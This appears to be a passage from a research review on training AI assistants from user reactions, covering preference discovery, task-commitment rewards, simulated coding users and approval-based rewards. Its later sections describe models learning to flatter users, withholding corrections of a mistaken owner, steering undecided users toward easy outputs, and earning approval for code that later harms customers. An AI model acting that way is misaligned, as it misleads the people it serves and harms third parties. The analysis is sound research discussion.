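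The untrained model mostly kept revising one draft, while the imitation-trained model kept offering options without settling on any. The best version did some of each, but its final pieces met only a third of the preferences, barely more than the untrained model's did. CollabLLM had learned mainly to ask clarifying questions, which the simulated users could not answer, so it discovered slightly fewer preferences than the Llama model it came from.

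Some of the benefit extended to other kinds of tasks. After training on creative writing alone, the best Llama version discovered 54.6% of preferences in a mixed set of 50 tasks that included travel plans, chart code and website components, compared with 48.8% for the best baseline. For the checkout, an agent with this skill might show the owner three possible messages for an unconfirmed payment instead of asking what tone the page should have.

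Kim, Lee and colleagues also had 75 people write with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with special instructions. If the groups were equal in size, DiscoverLLM's lead over the untrained model was one person. Some participants said that DiscoverLLM seemed to anticipate what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

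### Finding the right task among fifteen

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) also involves users whose wishes become clearer during the conversation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of decisions made without seeing the full state of the world. Here the assistant sees only the conversation, not the user's true task or how much of it the user has worked out so far. At each turn, it either continues talking or commits to starting work.

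After every turn, the researchers separately ask the model to rank 15 possible tasks, one of which is the true one. They convert the true task's rank into a score r from 0 (last) to 1 (first). If the model commits on turn T, then

CommitReward = 1.5r − 0.02T

A model that ranks the right task first after eight turns scores 1.5 − 0.16 = 1.34. One that ranks it second after two turns scores 1.5 × 13/14 − 0.04 ≈ 1.35. With these values, a quick near miss scores slightly higher than a slow success, although a shopper would probably rather answer six more questions than receive the wrong product. Dai and colleagues used the same formula with different values for training.

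When users started with very vague requests, 14 models on average ranked the right task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for command-line tasks. Guessing at random would succeed about 7% of the time. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

In a separate test with more concrete shopping requests, 50 people acting as assistants found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. The test had only five products, so the difference could be due to chance. In a more informative follow-up, models guessed from the conversations people had conducted, and their median success rose from about 25% to 49.5%. This shows that the models could work out the answer from a good conversation but did not conduct one themselves.

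Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping tasks.

| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product ranked first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Average turns before committing | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model right more often, but the larger change was that the model stopped being confident when it was wrong. That is useful if the assistant checks before buying something when it is uncertain. On the five products from the human study, though, training barely raised the model's score, from 26.6% to 27.5%.

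The user's true task in this set-up is fixed from the start, as is the tree in DiscoverLLM, so both methods train a model to uncover a preference that already exists in the simulation. A real owner might form a different preference depending on which drafts the agent showed.

### How well simulated users match real ones

Dai and colleagues found that assistants identified the right product about as often with real users (40.9%) as with their simulated shoppers (42.0%). But the real users were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The comparison does not cover the vague requests on which the models did worst.

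For coding, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from 89 recorded sessions, some from SWE-chat. A language model extracts from each recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. The simulated user can then respond when a new agent does something the original agent never did. For example, it objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

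A judge model rated how similar the simulated replies were to the real ones, from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf scored highest of the simulators tested, with 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row, so even the best simulator became less like the real user within three replies.

Kim, Wu and Kim also ran two agents on each session, telling one to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the second agent should score higher because it needs less correction. With SWE-WhatIf, the second agent scored higher 66.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other simulators ranged from 50.6% to 55.6%, which is statistically no better than chance. An agent trained against one of those might learn little about which actions people object to.

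In about half the replays, the simulated user in SWE-WhatIf asked for work the real user had never requested. Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them.

The simulator can miss unstated requirements because it treats a user's silence as acceptance and does not react to anything the recording provides no evidence about. For example, if no payment was charged twice in the original session, the simulated owner will not object when a new agent's module charges one twice. Kim, Wu and Kim use the simulator to compare agents. If it were used to produce training rewards, those rewards would miss the same requirements.

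### Approval as a reward

People often approve work before its faults become visible. Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the shop takes 50 orders a day and one in 500 payments times out, the retry module will double-charge a customer about once every ten days. The owner approves the code the same afternoon, so the model gets its reward, and Cursor could complete about 48 training cycles before the first customer complains. The earlier evidence from merged code showed that even careful maintainers cannot easily tell which changes will need a fix later.

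Cursor could wait longer and reward code that survives for a month without a related bug report. The data would then come from a much older version of the model, a problem the five-hour cycle avoids. It is also hard to tell which decision earned the reward in runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so Cursor added written feedback on particular moments when it trained Composer 2.5. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result.

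The person who reacts is also only one of the stakeholders. A developer decides whether to keep the retry module, but customers pay the duplicate charges and another programmer may have to maintain the code. Cursor doesn't record how the customers or the other programmer react. Training on the developer's reaction can even reward work that hurts other stakeholders, such as a quick fix that the developer likes but that leaves customers waiting.

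Models can also learn to please users. Kimi K2's rubrics forbid opening a reply with praise for the user, presumably because its developers had seen or expected flattery. The problem is more serious when the user is mistaken. The checkout's owner will be satisfied if the agent builds what they asked for. If it tells them that the timed-out payments went through, they may thank it, or they may be irritated and tell it to do as it was told. If enough owners respond with irritation, training will discourage the agent from making that correction, even though it was the most useful thing the agent could have said.

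Users who start without a clear preference are even easier to please. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over what these users come to want. A model rewarded for approval could steer them towards whatever is easiest for it to produce. It cannot learn to do this from their simulator, because the simulator's preferences are fixed, but it could learn to from real people's reactions.

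### Whether these rewards are verifiable

Su et al. and Jiang et al. both describe their methods as extensions of RLVR. All the rewards in this section can be computed automatically once the data exist, but they differ in what the program verifies.

| Reward | What produces the score | What a program can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving edits | Users keep or remove code | That the code is still there |
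| Keywords and format | Code compares the response with references | That the words and format match |
| Learned grader with a reference | A model judges whether two answers agree | Nothing beyond the model's verdict |
| Rubrics and yes-or-no principles | A model judges each criterion | Nothing beyond the model's verdict |
| DiscoverLLM | A model judges which preferences a reply reveals | The count of preferences and the length |
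| CommitReward | The true task's place in the ranking | The rank and the number of turns |

Surviving edits, keyword checks and CommitReward are strictly verifiable, since anyone with the same records would compute the same score. But like tests, they only measure a proxy. A line of code, for example, may survive because nobody read it. Rubrics and learned graders often come closer to what people care about, but their scores depend on the model doing the grading, and another model might score the same work differently. They are better described as learned rewards with explicit criteria. If an agent trained on them learns to offer the owner three versions of the payment message, that is evidence of what model graders can teach, but little evidence of what tests and proof checkers can teach alone.
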